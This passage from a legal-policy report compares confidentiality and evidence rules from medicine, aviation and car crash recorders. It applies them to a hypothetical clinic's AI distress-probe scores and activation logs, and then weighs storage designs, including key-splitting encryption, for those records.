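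| Flight data rules (14 CFR Part 193) | Safety data that airlines volunteer to the aviation regulator | Anyone who asks the regulator for it | The airline's own copy, through ordinary discovery |
| Driver Privacy Act (2015) | Data in a car's crash recorder | Anyone except the car's owner or lessee | The data, with consent or a court's permission |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 407 | Improvements made after an injury | Juries deciding who was at fault | Documents about the improvement, and some uses of them at trial |

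### Error reports in hospitals

The 2005 Act exists "to encourage the reporting and analysis of medical errors", according to the federal health department's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*. A hospital or clinic sends its reports to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies errors from several institutions. *42 U.S.C. § 299b–22* bars anyone from obtaining these reports through a subpoena, discovery or a freedom-of-information request. This protection is much stronger than the self-critical analysis privilege, which most federal courts have declined to recognise.

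The protection does not cover medical records or other original records, and a hospital cannot make an existing document privileged by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. The patient could therefore probably still obtain the clinic's score and flag, because the monitoring software logs them in any case. If the clinic's staff wrote an analysis for the organization explaining why nobody had answered the flag, that analysis would probably be privileged. The AI provider probably could not claim the privilege for its own analysis, because the Act is meant for licensed health care providers.

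A judge can release protected information for a criminal case after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act has no similar exception for an injured patient, no matter how much the patient needs the analysis.

Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville (2024) argue in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* that courts and litigants misunderstand the privilege. Hospitals have also invoked it outside malpractice cases. In *Tinal v Norton Healthcare* (2015), an employee suing for discrimination asked for records of errors attributed to her, and the hospital claimed the privilege. A clinic might similarly dismiss a nurse for ignoring an alert and then withhold an analysis showing that the alert never reached the nurse.

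### Cockpit recordings

After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board must publish the parts of the cockpit transcript it considers relevant, under the U.S. Code's section on *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*. Under *49 U.S.C. § 1154*, a judge can release the recording itself to a party in a lawsuit only after reviewing it privately and finding that the available transcript does not give the party enough information for a fair trial. The judge must then limit its use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence.

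The same sequence would suit internal-state records. A judge could start with the conversation, the score and the flag, and order the release of raw activations only if those were not enough for a fair trial. This is consistent with what Cen and colleagues argue, that one form of access can often substitute for another. However, the private review would need an independent expert, because a judge could not interpret 8,192 numbers without help, as they could a cockpit recording.

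Section 1154 also keeps the Board's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. According to Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law firm, investigators' factual reports remain admissible. Under a similar rule for AI, a jury could see a regulator's timeline of the clinic's alerts but not the regulator's opinion about who caused the injury.

### Flight data that airlines volunteer

Many airlines collect flight-recorder data on ordinary flights to look for dangerous trends. In the 1990s, airlines in these programs let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspect the results but not take the data away, because the public might then obtain the data under freedom-of-information law. FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) introduced Part 193 to solve this problem.

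Before the FAA designates information as protected, it must find that disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering the information and that withholding it is consistent with safety. The FAA then refuses freedom-of-information requests for it, and releases it under subpoena only if the agency and the company agree or a court orders the release (eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*). The FAA can still disclose the information to correct a continuing danger or to help a criminal investigation.

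Part 193 covers the FAA's copy but does not make the airline's own records privileged. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise a privilege for pilots' voluntary safety reports in litigation over a crash at Lexington. Under a similar rule for AI, if a provider volunteered its probe scores to a regulator, a journalist could not get them from the regulator, but the patient could still demand the provider's copy.

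Some commenters on the draft rule objected that it would let the industry hide safety problems. The FAA replied that it would learn of problems it would not otherwise hear about. Others wanted compulsory reporting, but the FAA argued that companies then report "exactly what is required and nothing more". This is a good argument for protecting engineers' explanations, which depend on their cooperation, but a weaker one for protecting a table of probe scores, which a regulator could require a company to export.

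### Crash recorders in cars

The Driver Privacy Act protects the person described by the data in a car's recorder more than the company that made the recorder. The data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's authorisation to access them, except for federal investigations, medical emergencies and safety research that identifies no one (Mondaq's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns*).

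A similar law for AI would have to define carefully who owns the log. Hirst Applegate, a Wyoming law firm, points out that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who need not have owned the car at the time of the accident. An insurer that buys the wreck might therefore be able to give permission. If an AI law gave the data to the "account holder", the clinic might own the patient's distress score, because the clinic has the contract with the provider.

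An AI company could keep recent activations in memory and save them only when a probe raised a flag. A car's event data recorder works in a similar way. It runs continuously but stores data only after a major event, such as a crash or an airbag deployment, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015). The committee cited an estimate that manufacturers voluntarily installed recorders in about 96% of new vehicles. In 2024 the federal road safety agency adopted a rule that lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20.

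### Improvements after an injury

If the provider lowers the threshold of its distress probe from 0.60 to 0.50 after the patient's injury, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the patient from using the change to prove that the provider was negligent or that the old probe was defective. The patient can use the change for other purposes, such as to help rebut a claim by the provider that a lower threshold was not feasible. The rule restricts evidence at trial and does not stop the patient from obtaining documents about the change in discovery.

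Rule 407 generally does not protect the investigation that led to the improvement. The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2021) quotes a 1995 ruling that the rule "does not bar evidence of a party's own analysis of events". The provider could therefore use the rule to keep the new threshold from the jury, but not to keep out an engineer's report that the old one was too high.

Courts disagree about whether the improvement must have anything to do with the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two cases about medical products. In *Chlopek* (2007), a federal appeals court excluded a new warning label on a cooling device and considered the company's reason for changing it irrelevant. In *Davol* (2021), about a hernia implant, a trial judge required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. McQuillan prefers the second approach. If the provider replaced its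 probe a year later to save money, and the new one happened to detect more distress, the change would probably stay out of evidence under *Chlopek*, but the patient might be able to use it under *Davol*.

Rule 407 may not apply if the provider responds to the injury only by starting to save its scores. The rule covers measures that would have made the injury less likely, and a saved score does not protect anyone unless somebody acts on it.

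### Whether protection produces more reports

Denmark's parliament passed a law in 2001 that made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment for what they reported. Reports to Naviair, the state air traffic control company, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law introduced both protections together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase.

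The evidence for the 2005 medical Act is less direct. The US health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. These figures show that hospitals use the system, but not that they report more errors than they would without the privilege.

Both examples involve people deciding whether to report something. A probe logs a score automatically, so confidentiality would not change what it records. But it could affect whether a manager installs the log, or whether an engineer writes down why the probe failed. The American airlines were already recording flight data before Part 193 but refused to hand it over. This suggests that confidentiality may encourage sharing and analysis more than recording.

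### Safe harbours proposed for AI

A safe harbour is a rule that shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Recent proposals for AI differ in whom they would shield.

- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over their products' errors when professionals such as doctors use the products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The bill probably would not cover the clinic's assistant, which advises patients directly.
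- Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers. Certified developers would receive protection from liability for their customers' misuse of models.
- Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), want legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test AI systems and report flaws in good faith.

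In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied incident reporting in other safety-critical industries and treated reporters' anonymity and the enforcement of reporting as separate design choices. A regulator could therefore require a provider to report an unanswered distress flag and still conceal which engineer raised the alarm.

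With liability protection, the patient might get the distress score but be unable to win compensation, whereas confidentiality would still allow the patient to sue but might leave them without some of the evidence.

### What a qualified protection might say

The following wording is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It combines features of the medical and aviation laws.

1. If a company prepares an analysis of internal-state records for a designated safety body and submits it, the analysis is confidential and inadmissible in civil cases.
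2. Conversations, scores, flags and other underlying facts stay discoverable, even if the company attaches them to the analysis.
3. A court may order disclosure of raw activations only if the conversation and the other stored records are not enough for a fair trial.
4. The protection lapses for an incident if the company knowingly withholds relevant records from the regulator or falsifies them.
5. The protection never covers deletion. Preservation duties and patients' rights over their data continue to apply, and evidence that someone deleted records stays admissible.

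Under this rule, the patient could get the 0.62 score, the flag and proof that the nurse received the alert, but not the engineers' paper on why the threshold was badly chosen. An expert could still reach the same conclusion by testing the probe.

The fourth clause makes the protection less predictable, because a company could lose it years later. The FAA considered it essential for companies to know in advance whether the agency would protect their information. Limiting the clause to *knowing* misconduct reduces this problem but also makes the clause harder to enforce.

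The rule alone would also do little to persuade a cautious company to save scores, because they would still be discoverable. It might help indirectly if confidentiality encouraged engineers to study the scores and prevent injuries, since fewer lawsuits could make the log worth keeping. Otherwise, lawmakers would need a stronger rule, such as a duty to keep flags.

### Five ways to store the clinic's records

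The table compares five storage designs. The plaintiff could be this patient or someone else who was harmed. The last column covers the patient's privacy and rights.

| Design | Investigator | Plaintiff | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score during the answer, store nothing | Cannot review past alerts | Has no stored proof of a warning | Faces no added risk of a leak, but has no score to inspect or dispute |
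| Keep flags only | Can count alerts but not check them | Can show that a warning existed | Has a small but sensitive record on file |
| Keep scores long and raw activations briefly | Can examine recent failures closely | Can get scores, but activations only by acting fast | Is highly exposed for a short time |
| Encrypt, with a third party holding keys | Gets full records, but more slowly | May need an order against the key holder | Is safer from leaks and curious staff |
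| Keep the text and the model's weights | Can recompute activations and try new probes | Can request a supervised rerun | Has the full conversation on file |

**Storing nothing.** The library Khatri describes lets a probe stop an answer partway through and lets the operator choose what happens if the probe takes too long. If the clinic had set the system to continue after a timeout, nobody could later tell whether the probe had scored the patient's message. The library can also export counts of errors and discarded readings. Daily totals would show, without identifying any patient, that the monitor was failing on 3 November.

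A log that keeps only flags does not show whether a "yes" came from a score of 0.601 or 0.99. Saving the score and probe version with each flag would fix this and take almost no extra storage.

**Keeping activations briefly.** At a million conversations a day, two years of scores take up about 5.8 TB, while a week of activations from one layer takes up 231 TB. If the provider saved activations only from flagged conversations, as car recorders save data only around a crash, and 1% of conversations were flagged, a week of activations would take up 2.3 TB.

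The comparison with cars is flawed because a crash sets off the recorder even if the driver never noticed the danger, but if a probe misses distress, the evidence of that error isn't saved. The provider could partly correct this by saving a random sample of unflagged conversations and by letting nurses and patients ask it to save a particular one. Keeping activations for only one week may also be too short. If the patient's lawyer wrote on 20 November, the activations from 3 November would have been deleted ten days earlier.

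**Encrypting with shared keys.** Adding noise to activations has not reliably protected their contents without spoiling their usefulness, as Bell found, but encryption can hide them completely until someone needs them. The provider could divide the key so that no organisation can open the log alone. Suppose the key is 7. The provider draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives out three points on it:

- the clinic gets (1, 10);
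- the provider keeps (2, 13);
- an independent body gets (3, 16).

The clinic and the independent body can calculate the slope, (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, and then the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The key can't be calculated from one point alone, because lines with every possible starting value pass through that point. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers. The provider must also destroy its copy of the complete key.

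With this arrangement, the provider cannot block an investigation by refusing to cooperate. But the clinic and the provider could still open the log together without telling the independent body. That body would also need clear rules about when to help. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and passes its analysis to the FAA. The FAA values the scheme but cannot use it to question the pilots or check whether anyone has fixed the reported problems.

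A court may be able to obtain the log even if it is encrypted. If the provider's contract lets it demand the independent body's share of the key, a court would probably treat the log as under the provider's control. The provider could give each patient a separate key and destroy that key to erase the patient's rows, so a litigation hold would have to cover the keys as well as the log.

**Keeping the text and weights.** Instead of storing activations, a provider could keep the conversations and the model's weights, and rerun the model when activations are needed. A model of the size used in these estimates has roughly 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. Ten versions would need 1.4 TB and two years of conversations about 5.8 TB, while two years of activations from one layer would need 24 PB. The provider could also give an independent body a digital fingerprint of each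 version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An expert could then check that a rerun used the model that had answered the patient.

In a supervised rerun, a neutral technician watches the provider run the probes that the plaintiff's expert chose. This would help plaintiffs who cannot afford the hardware to run the probes themselves, though they would still need to pay the expert. Cen and colleagues count computing power and expertise among the main inequalities between the two sides.

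The clinic's best choice is probably to keep the text, the model versions, and the original scores and flags. The scores and flags show what happened at 09:14, which a rerun cannot prove. The clinic may need to keep much of the conversation as a medical record anyway. Storing raw activations from every conversation would add a second copy of the patients' words but little evidence that a rerun could not provide. A shop that deletes its customers' chats after a day would have to keep far more personal data under this design, so saving only flags and scores would suit it better.
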